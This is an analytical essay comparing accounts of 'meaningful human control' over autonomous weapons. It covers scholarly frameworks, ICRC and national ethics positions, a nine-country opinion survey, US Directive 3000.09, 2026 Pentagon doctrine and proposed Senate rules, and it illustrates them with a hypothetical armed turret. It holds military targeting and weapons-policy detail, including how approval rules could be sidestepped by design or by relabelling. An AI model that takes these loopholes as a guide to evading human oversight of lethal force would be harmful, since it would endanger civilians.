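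Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, told the Human Rights Council that year that people must retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. By May 2014 "meaningful human control" was a major theme of the UN talks. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people had begun to use the phrase without the words "individual attacks", so it was no longer clear what they wanted to control. Someone with an off switch has control over a turret, for example, but may not have considered each shot it fires.

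### One turret, used in three ways

The main accounts of meaningful human control are easier to compare on a single design. Suppose a turret's classifier finds a vehicle and puts a picture of it on a screen with a label. If the operator touches the picture, the turret aims and fires. (ATLAS also required a trigger pull.) An army could use this turret in at least three ways:

- **Careful.** Each picture opens a live close-up from the gun's sight. The operator knows the mission and the area, has trained with the classifier's typical errors, and can take his time or refuse.
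- **Rushed.** The operator sees a cropped still picture, the label and a score. A new picture arrives every three seconds.
- **Automatic.** Nobody touches anything. A commander switches the turret on for 20 minutes in a stretch of desert where he expects only enemy vehicles, and it fires at whatever it labels as an armoured vehicle. He can switch it off.

None of the authors below assessed this turret, so the verdicts are applications of their criteria and not their own conclusions.

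The careful version fits Article 36's requirements better. The rushed version meets the requirement for action but not the one for information, because the operator learns nothing about who is standing near the vehicle. Article 36 (2015) later told British MPs that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

The automatic version is harder to judge. The group thinks a person must do more than set a mission's parameters. But it accepts that one attack can include several target objects. It also acknowledges that users of existing automatic anti-missile guns rely on understanding the sensor and limiting where and how long it operates. Firing at a single enemy column might therefore count as one attack. If the turret fired at one unrelated vehicle after another for 20 minutes, each would need its own timely consideration, and the control would no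 longer be meaningful.

### Horowitz and Scharre's three components

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, wanted a definition that fits the way soldiers already use weapons. They begin with a case that any definition should exclude, in which a person sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. A human fires every shot but doesn't know what he is firing at or why.

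The rushed operator is close to this. But so, at first sight, is a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. Everything he knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and he may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre think the pilot is in control, because he combines the sensor data with what he knows about the weapon, the likely targets and the situation, and then judges whether the shot is lawful. Their three components are:

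1. The operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

No one person needs to have all the information. A pilot who bombs a planned target relies on the officers who selected it, and each of them answers for his own part. This makes the account more lenient than Article 36's. If reconnaissance had just established that every vehicle in a valley was hostile, even the rushed operator might know enough, though he would not on a village road.

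The automatic turret can also be under meaningful human control. When Horowitz and Scharre were writing, at least 30 countries had defences that could fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a button press for each target. People controlled these defences by setting the rules, switching them on and supervising them, which Horowitz and Scharre consider meaningful control. Control of the turret would be meaningful too if tests in similar desert supported the commander's confidence. That condition is hard to meet, because telling an enemy carrier from a friendly one is much harder than telling an incoming rocket from everything else in the sky.

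Horowitz and Scharre contrast their approach with a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics. ICRAC wanted a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate, and a way to quickly suspend or abort the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people who used catapults never had full awareness of the target area and couldn't call back a stone. A tank crew can't recall a shell either. Under a strict reading of ICRAC's standard, the careful turret and every tank in service would fail.

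Horowitz and Scharre also identify a disagreement about the purpose of meaningful human control. Some lawyers see it as a way to ensure that soldiers can comply with existing law. Others want it to be an additional rule, so that using a weapon could be illegal even if every shot met the tests of distinction and proportionality. The second group has to justify the extra rule, and Horowitz and Scharre list three possible reasons: accountability when a weapon fails, moral responsibility for decisions to kill, and the danger that one malfunction could lead a weapon to attack many wrong targets.

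### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with a severe phobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and still be unable to. His mind causes his behaviour, but the process behind it doesn't respond to reasons in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to machines by treating the weapon, its screen and its operators as parts of a single decision process.

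Their first condition is **tracking**, which means that the whole system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, the system tracks whether there are children near the target if it would register them if they were there, and would not register any if they weren't. In testing terms, this resembles high recall with a low false-alarm rate, but in all the situations that might plausibly arise, not just in the test set. The system must also behave differently because of what it registers.

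They illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It appeared to work well, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect snow. It would have misclassified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The second condition is **tracing**. The outcome must be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use the system, understands what it can do, and is properly answerable for the outcome. This person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of the shot. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a duty to check the system beforehand. For example, a pilot who will have to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system should find out, personally or through others, whether it will let him do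 what he ought to do. Its designers must not make it impossible to find this out.

Suppose the turret's operator approves a shot at an enemy carrier that the system has labelled correctly. Tracking depends on what would have happened if the target had been an armoured ambulance of the same shape. If the careful operator would have noticed the red cross and refused, the system tracks the reason for sparing ambulances. If the rushed operator would have approved the shot anyway, the system doesn't track that reason, and even the shot at the real carrier was not under meaningful human control. The other accounts also give grounds for criticising a correct shot, but tracking explains most clearly why such a shot shouldn't reassure an army.

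Tracing depends on facts that an observer beside the turret couldn't see. Suppose engineers update the classifier overnight and nobody tells the crew. The next morning the operator looks just as carefully, but he no longer understands what errors the software makes. Responsibility may trace back to the officer who released the update, if that officer understood it. If nobody did, the tracing condition isn't met. The same problem would violate Horowitz and Scharre's third component. It would violate Article 36's requirements only if "information" includes knowledge of the software's errors.

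Unlike Article 36, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require a person to act before each attack. The reasons the system tracks may be those of a commander, a designer or a legislator. In principle, then, the automatic turret could meet their standard. But it would have to hold fire if a crew climbed out of a damaged carrier with their hands up, even in an empty desert, where many other reasons not to fire are absent.

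The account's main weakness is that it doesn't settle which reasons matter or how reliably a system must respond to them. It allows that a threshold may be necessary and that people may disagree about the relevant norms. It also allows that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

SIPRI's *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a report written with the ICRC, takes a more practical approach. Its starting point is that someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The longer it operates and the wider its area, the less the user can predict. The report proposes three kinds of control to reduce this uncertainty or compensate for it:

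| Kind of control | Examples | On the turret |
|---|---|---|
| On the weapon | Excluding people as targets; limiting time and area; excluding machine learning | Only armoured vehicles, for 20 minutes, within a marked area |
| On the surroundings | Avoiding or excluding civilians and civilian objects | Desert with no road or settlement |
| On supervision | A person who can intervene and switch the weapon off | A live view, with enough time to stop the shot |

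An army can combine these measures according to the situation. For the automatic turret, strict limits on targets and surroundings could make up for some of the missing supervision. But if the army adopted the measure that excludes weapons whose machine-learning software is unpredictable or unexplainable by design, it could not let this classifier fire the gun automatically, even in an empty desert.

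SIPRI and the ICRC ask whether, and under what circumstances, approving or vetoing a machine's proposal would be enough human engagement in a decision to use force, but they leave the question open.

The verdicts compare as follows:

| Account | Careful | Rushed | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Meaningful, if those involved are accountable | Not meaningful, because the operator lacks information | Probably not meaningful if the turret attacks a series of unrelated vehicles |
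| Horowitz and Scharre | Meaningful | Not meaningful, unless earlier intelligence has settled what the vehicles are | Can be meaningful, with good tests and training |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Meaningful, if the operator would notice reasons not to fire and someone understands the system | Not meaningful | Possible in principle, but not if the turret would ignore a surrender |
| SIPRI and ICRC | Strong supervision | Weak supervision, so the other limits must compensate | Depends on the other limits, and on whether they exclude machine learning |

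The rushed version is flawed under all of these accounts, even though a human approves every shot. The accounts differ mainly on the automatic version, in which no human approves each shot. A law that only required a person to approve each shot would permit the rushed turret on a village road and forbid the automatic one in an empty desert. Only Article 36's account comes close to supporting the ban on the automatic turret in the desert, and none supports permitting the rushed one on the village road.

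### What the ICRC and the ethics bodies concluded

The ICRC (2021) objects to autonomous weapons because their users do not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. In its view this makes the effects hard to anticipate and limit, and replaces human judgement about the use of force. The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026), which it presented in August, recommends amending the draft elements from the UN talks to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and to restrict the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature.

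Under these rules the automatic turret could fire at troop carriers but not at pickup trucks, even trucks full of enemy soldiers. This would put armies at a considerable disadvantage in a war like the one in Ukraine, but this distinction between vehicles fits what a classifier can recognise.

The proposed limits concern autonomous weapons, so they might not apply to the rushed turret, whose owner could argue that a person selects every target. Armies could then avoid the limits by adding an approval button, so any treaty built on the ICRC's proposals would need a standard for deciding when an approval counts as a selection.

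France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, set a different limit in 2021. It rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons because they would break the chain of command and conflict with the law of war and human dignity. It defined such weapons as systems that could change their own operating rules and act without a human command assessing the situation. The committee accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, provided that commanders set their tasks and limits. The automatic turret can't rewrite its own limits, so it would not be fully autonomous under this definition. Few armies would want the weapons the committee rejected, so most of the difficult cases fall under its conditions for partial autonomy.

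Two Dutch advisory councils, one on international affairs and one on public international law, reached a similarly permissive conclusion in a joint report in 2015. They argued that people could exercise meaningful control in the "wider loop" by deciding which kinds of target to attack, considering the possible harm and choosing to deploy the weapon, even if they can't stop it afterwards. This argument fits a weapon launched at a known group of tanks better than a turret waiting for whatever comes along, because the people deploying the turret have less information to assess.

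The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems was more concerned with the British government's vagueness. In its 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, it urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, since a ministry can hardly regulate weapons it has not defined. It also urged the government to build human control into every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment. For the turret, control at the design stage would include choosing the categories and threshold.

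Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the Holy See's objection as an example of the view that letting a machine control a person's life or death is wrong in principle, however advanced the machine. Pope Francis took the same position at the G7 summit in 2024, where he called for a ban on autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

### The dignity argument and the replies to it

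The Holy See's position is close to what philosophers call the dignity argument. It can be put in three steps:

1. Killing a person is permissible only if someone recognises the victim as a person and could decide to spare him.
2. An autonomous weapon applies force when sensor data match a target profile. It can't recognise anyone as a person, and its user isn't making a decision about this one.
3. Using the weapon against people therefore wrongs them, even if the attack is lawful and accurate.

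Heyns told a UN meeting in 2016 that the victims "become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". SIPRI and the ICRC separate two complaints in his argument, that the weapon reduces a human being to data and that nobody can exercise discretion. A soldier can spare an enemy he could lawfully kill, perhaps because the man is obviously terrified or very young. Programming a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag would not restore that discretion, because the programmers would have had to foresee the situation.

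The most common reply is that soldiers have long killed people without recognising them. An artillery crew firing at a map reference never sees its victims, and nobody decides whether to spare any of them. If the automatic turret violates dignity, much of modern artillery seems to violate it too. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the artillery crew at least chose the place and the moment. That is a real difference in control, but it doesn't give the victims the recognition required by the argument's first step. Defenders could instead accept that long-range artillery is also morally troubling, though few governments would agree.

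A second reply is that a human does decide, only earlier. The commander who switches on the turret knows that it may kill people and chooses to let it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory partly supports this reply, because under it, delegating a decision to a machine does not automatically remove human responsibility. But the commander can be fully responsible for killing someone without ever having considered that person.

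The consequentialist reply is harder to answer. Suppose the turret would kill eight people in a battle and a human gunner would kill ten, including two civilians he mistook for soldiers. Those two would presumably prefer to live, and it is not obvious that respect for dignity requires their deaths. Defenders of the dignity argument have to hold either that being killed by a machine is a separate wrong, serious enough to outweigh saving some lives, or that machines would not save lives in practice. The second claim is empirical and has little to do with dignity.

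Critics also point out that a soldier who can show mercy can kill out of hatred or revenge too, and that there is nothing dignified about being killed by someone who despises you. This weakens the claim that a human killer is always better for the victim. Mercy still has value, though, because armies can punish revenge killings without taking away soldiers' freedom to hold fire.

The complaint about discretion seems stronger than the complaint about data because discretion changes what happens to people. Approval in three seconds is unsatisfactory for the same reason, since the operator has almost no chance to show mercy. The complaint is strongest for weapons that target individual people and irrelevant for guns that shoot down rockets. Tanks fall in between because they have people inside. SIPRI and the ICRC acknowledge that the ethical concerns could extend to attacks on occupied vehicles,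 and that a strict version of the argument would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons except those aimed at uninhabited military targets. A ban limited to weapons that target people directly therefore can't be justified by dignity alone. It also needs the practical argument that a machine can recognise a tank more reliably than it can tell a soldier from a civilian.

### Is the idea too vague, or too demanding?

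Even supporters of meaningful human control complain that nobody knows what it requires. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, wants states to apply it to all weapons, but calls the standard useless and potentially harmful until someone refines it, and proposes a three-factor test. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* notes that experts have not agreed on the threshold, let alone on the steps that would meet it. Liu and Xu found still no universally accepted definition in 2025. Horowitz and Scharre had warned in 2015 that an undefined phrase could seem to solve a problem while people still meant different things by it.

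Scharre (2023) describes the American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as a centrepiece of the US position at the UN. That phrase is hardly more precise, so the vagueness of "meaningful human control" isn't a good reason to prefer the American wording.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for ICRAC, defend the ambiguity of "meaningful human control" as constructive. States had spent years arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins, and the phrase let them discuss what people should do without first settling that question. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat it as a placeholder and derive its content from the arguments for keeping people involved: compliance with the law, responsibility and dignity.

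This defence is reasonable for a phrase used in negotiations but weaker for a rule that a tank commander has to follow. The law of war contains other vague words, such as "excessive" and "feasible", but military manuals and court judgments have given soldiers some guidance on those. Most of the equivalent guidance on meaningful human control has yet to be developed. That work would probably not have to start from nothing, because quite different accounts of the term agree that, in the turret example, a hurried touch on a cropped picture is not enough.

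The objection that the standard asks too much is fair against ICRAC's 2014 version, but much less so against versions that require only "adequate" information. Some officers also worry that any real check would make their weapons too slow. But SIPRI and the ICRC report that military experts at the UN talks saw little use for a weapon that nobody controls, because an unpredictable weapon endangers friendly troops and may work against the commander's plan. Armies and campaigners mostly disagree about how much time to spend on each shot, which is easier to negotiate than a principle.

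### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth and colleagues propose speaking of "command" instead of "control". They argue that "control" assumes a simple machine and a person who manages its every move, and that this assumption limits what armies can do as robots become more capable.

The difference comes from military doctrine. In Australian doctrine, command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. Many Western armies also practise mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, its limits and the result he wants, and trusts his subordinates to decide how to achieve it. If the situation changes and they can't reach him, they are supposed to act on their own initiative, guided by his intent.

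For the turret, this would shift attention from the commander's touch to the commander's order. The commander might assign the turret a road to block, prohibit fire towards the village and decide how much risk of error to accept. The turret could then handle individual vehicles with less supervision. This view describes some real decisions, such as the choice of area and threshold, better than the language of control does.

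The weak point is trust. A commander trusts a lieutenant because they share an understanding of the purpose and the lieutenant can recognise when an order no longer serves it. A classifier has no such understanding. If refugees start using the road, a sensible lieutenant will stop firing without being told, but the turret will keep applying its labels. Hepworth and colleagues consider this problem when they assess how far machines can meet each principle of mission command. For several principles, their answer is "yes and no", depending on the machine's role. Delegating to a turret also doesn't add a responsible person to the chain, as delegating to a lieutenant does, because a lieutenant can face a court martial.

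Meaningful human command is therefore most useful as an addition to meaningful human control, because it draws attention to the orders and limits that come before an engagement. If it replaced control, an army could describe the automatic turret as a trusted subordinate and stop asking who considered the shot. The new term also leaves the old difficulty of defining what counts as meaningful.

### What people in nine countries think

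Campaigners often claim public support for human control. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, tested how far it goes. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"):

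| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

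In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system came last. Among the lethal uses, support fell at each step towards autonomy. But last place did not mean rejection. The average rating for the autonomous lethal system was below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

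The researchers then looked for attitudes associated with support for all six uses together. Belief that AI benefits society had the strongest association, with support 0.45 points higher for each extra point on that scale. A greater willingness to use military force went with an increase of 0.17 points. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to the overall score. In a further analysis that the researchers had not preregistered, this opposition predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system, and the association was about eight times as strong as for the six uses together. People who object to "killer robots" seem to object to these weapons specifically, not to military AI in general.

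People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They may have thought that their own army must have a technology this dangerous, or they may just have considered AI important in both good and bad ways. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was among people within the same country. The sample did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where respondents might have had more direct experience of such weapons.

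The wording probably made the autonomous system look better than it would in many real cases. The question described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", so respondents didn't have to consider a false label or a civilian vehicle. The researchers expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition. The question about attack options is the closest to the one-touch turret, but it didn't mention how much time a person would have to consider a suggestion. The results are good evidence that people care whether a human is involved in lethal force, but they can't show whether a three-second approval would satisfy them.

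## National rules on autonomy in weapons

Soldiers have to follow their own government's rules on autonomy, and some of those rules are more binding than others. A statute binds a defence ministry until the legislature changes it. A ministry's directive binds its officials and soldiers, but the ministry can rewrite it. Doctrine describes how the armed forces expect to fight, and commanders have some room to depart from it. Assurances that officials give to journalists are not binding. The United States has published unusually detailed rules, which makes them the easiest to apply to an armed vehicle.

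### How Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's main directive on the subject, replaced a 2012 version. It applies to the whole department and covers weapons from design to combat use. It excludes mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. A program that recommends targets to a headquarters may therefore fall outside it.

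American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service points out, although some news reports have described it as a ban. The US directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target, and its categories correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop. In a **semi-autonomous** weapon, an operator selects each individual target or "specific target group", but the software may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the weapon. Under the directive, an **operator-supervised** weapon is a kind of **autonomous** weapon whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

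Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank is not. An officer who orders an attack on the six tanks beside a bridge has selected a group. If he sends a drone to attack anything its classifier labels "T-72", he has only chosen a type, and the drone is autonomous even if he also drew the search area. A drone that follows the one truck its pilot locked on to is semi-autonomous.

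Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case between these two. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't specify whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. To do so, the drones would have to recognise the same tanks, and a classifier that identifies only types can't distinguish them from others of the same model. If other tanks of that model could be in the area, treating the swarm as autonomous seems the safer reading.

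### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The standard doesn't require manual control. A person can meet it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then operates by itself.

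Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to see easily what they have to do and what the system will do, and must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must check the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

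The text makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds of risk and reliability are set, but it gives no figures for them or for an acceptable error rate. It says that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. That is reasonable, since a gun that never fires is useless, but the officials responsible for a turret still have to decide how many real targets it may miss in order to flag fewer civilian cars.

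### The senior review and its exemptions

In the United States, autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research for the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

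Before development, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has a realistic test plan. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials need demonstrations that the controls and training work, results from tests in realistic conditions, and a final legal review. They also need a way to notice when changes in the surroundings or the data could cause failures, and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

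This process addresses some of the problems with retraining a classifier, because a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. Moving an automatic turret from the desert to towns would probably require a new review. A monthly update with more pictures of the same vehicles might not, although it would still need testing. Because only substantial differences require a new review, officials have to decide how much a classifier can change through a series of small updates before it needs one.

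The review also comes fairly late. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and for most smaller projects formal development begins only after a preliminary design review. An army can therefore experiment with an autonomous turret and take it to an exercise before the senior officials have approved it.

Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
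2. operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against urgent or massed attacks, provided that they select only materiel targets;
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel targets only; and
4. autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, which could include jamming a drone.

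The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, although the Congressional Research Service's summary gives the impression that they go through it too. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment and pass testing and a legal review.

The exemption for defending crewed platforms makes sense because a salvo of incoming missiles leaves a tank crew no time to approve each shot. "Materiel" normally means equipment, so the exemption doesn't allow a turret to select infantry. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an enemy tank that is turning its gun towards the vehicle. The directive refers to weapons that "intercept" attacks, which fits incoming drones and rockets much better than the vehicles that launch them. But an official could argue that turning the gun is an urgent attack and that a tank is materiel even with three people inside. The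 Pentagon could settle this by stating whether an occupied vehicle can ever be a materiel target under the exemption.

### The directive applied to three turrets

The table applies the directive to one turret with three different firing rules. The classifications follow from the directive's text and are not Pentagon rulings.

| | Suggests targets | Fires under supervision | Fires alone |
|---|---|---|---|
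| How it works | The software shows possible targets, and the operator selects one and orders the shot | The turret selects and fires while an operator watches and can stop it | The turret selects and fires, and nobody can step in |
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
| Senior review | No, unless the turret also has an autonomous mode | Yes, unless it only defends against urgent or massed attacks by drones, missiles or other materiel | Yes, if it fires bullets or shells |
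| Testing and legal review | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column includes the turret whose operator has three seconds to approve a cropped picture. Because a person selects every target, the turret doesn't need the senior review. Reviewers could still object that the directive calls for operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions", or that the training is inadequate. But the directive sets no minimum time for looking at a target, and an official who wanted to approve this turret could probably do so.

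A Bullfrog turret that shoots down drones from a crewed combat vehicle would fall in the second column and qualify for its exemption, provided the operator can stop it in time. If the Army also let it fire automatically at trucks on a road, the turret would need the senior review, even though the gun, the camera and perhaps the classifier were the same.

A similar exemption could cover an uncrewed robot defending itself against drones, but only if its gun stops firing when the radio link fails, because otherwise it would no longer be operator-supervised.

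The third column doesn't mean the turret is forbidden. The officials can approve it, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive their review in "cases of urgent military need".

An army can also keep a capable weapon in the first column by ordering its soldiers to use it that way. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. The chief executive of its maker, Anduril, said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. The directive partly addresses this problem by forbidding senior commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that would require the senior review unless they have that approval. But a rule is a weaker safeguard than a gun that can't fire without soldiers, because they can bypass the rule with a switch, particularly when they are losing a battle.

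The directive allows offensive fully autonomous weapons once the officials approve them, so its text doesn't support Just Security's reading that the United States doesn't currently authorise any. Outsiders can't tell how often the process leads to an approval, because none appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing such weapons.

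### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In January 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that put speed first. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, quote from it: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In April the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the process the US military uses to decide what to attack. The Pentagon didn't publish the doctrine, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy and described it in June, in a report that NDTV republished.

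The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates actions. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a move from the first turret in the table to the second. It adds that the speed of future warfare and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which would correspond to the third turret.

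Other passages of the doctrine are more cautious and warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix states that automation doesn't replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war. The document also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI supports, but according to Bloomberg it doesn't supply them.

The chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. A turret that initiates attacks would still need to comply with Directive 3000.09. But the forecast can influence what the services buy and train for, and it is harder to debate because the latest public version dates from 2018.

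Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. The official did not define "critical" or make any commitment about future systems. The Navy's Phalanx gun already selects and fires at incoming missiles under human supervision, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's own definition. The statement can still be true if the official didn't count Phalanx's software as AI.

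### NSPM-11 and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), an order on the use of AI in intelligence and war. Just Security reports that NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09.

No updated directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the text and not released it. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and to explain why, so their members may know more than the public does. The 2023 version remains the latest public one, and there is no public evidence that the review has loosened or tightened it.

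NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon to carry out a review, but the published accounts don't show that it settles how much human judgment the new version must require. Just Security suggested keeping the definitions but clarifying them, for example by explaining how narrow a "specific target group" has to be and where AI agents that plan attacks belong. Such clarifications would help the officers who write firing rules. Widening "specific target group" to include "any enemy armoured vehicle in this valley" would instead reclassify many autonomous weapons as semi-autonomous and exempt them from the senior review, even though their software hadn't changed.

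The Pentagon is preparing to buy more of these weapons. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The day after Hegseth's announcement, the Army issued its own guidance, which calls for faster fielding of autonomous combat vehicles and artillery by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. If those vehicles select their own targets, the three senior officials could have many more weapons to review and less time for each.

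### What Congress has required and what it has only proposed

Existing American statutes on autonomous weapons mostly require the Pentagon to report what it does. Besides the rule on changes to the directive, a law Congress passed in 2024 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Another, from 2025, does not prevent waivers of the senior review but requires the Pentagon to disclose them to Congress. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver and describe the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex.

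The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to go further. In June 2026 it added rules on human judgment to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The draft followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which argued that AI wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) summarises the main provisions:

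- Personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, intervene, end its operation and take manual control through a fail-safe.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.
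- The Pentagon must maintain a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- AI may not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish the process by reissuing its own directive.

The rules on supervision could change more. Directive 3000.09 allows officials to approve a weapon that nobody can stop once it is active. A law requiring every system to permit supervision and intervention would ban a turret that fires on its own and a drone that searches for targets without a radio link. The committee probably did not intend this, because the same draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

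The bills behind the draft leave similar room for interpretation. Much of the draft follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which would have the Pentagon sort systems by the level of human judgment needed to reduce the risk to its own personnel and to civilians (U.S. Senate, 2026). This is more useful than a single vague standard because officials would at least have to assign a level to each weapon. The draft also uses parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). That bill refers to people guaranteeing human responsibility by supervising or stopping a system's use of force "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could use those words to defend a design that gives a person no way to intervene.

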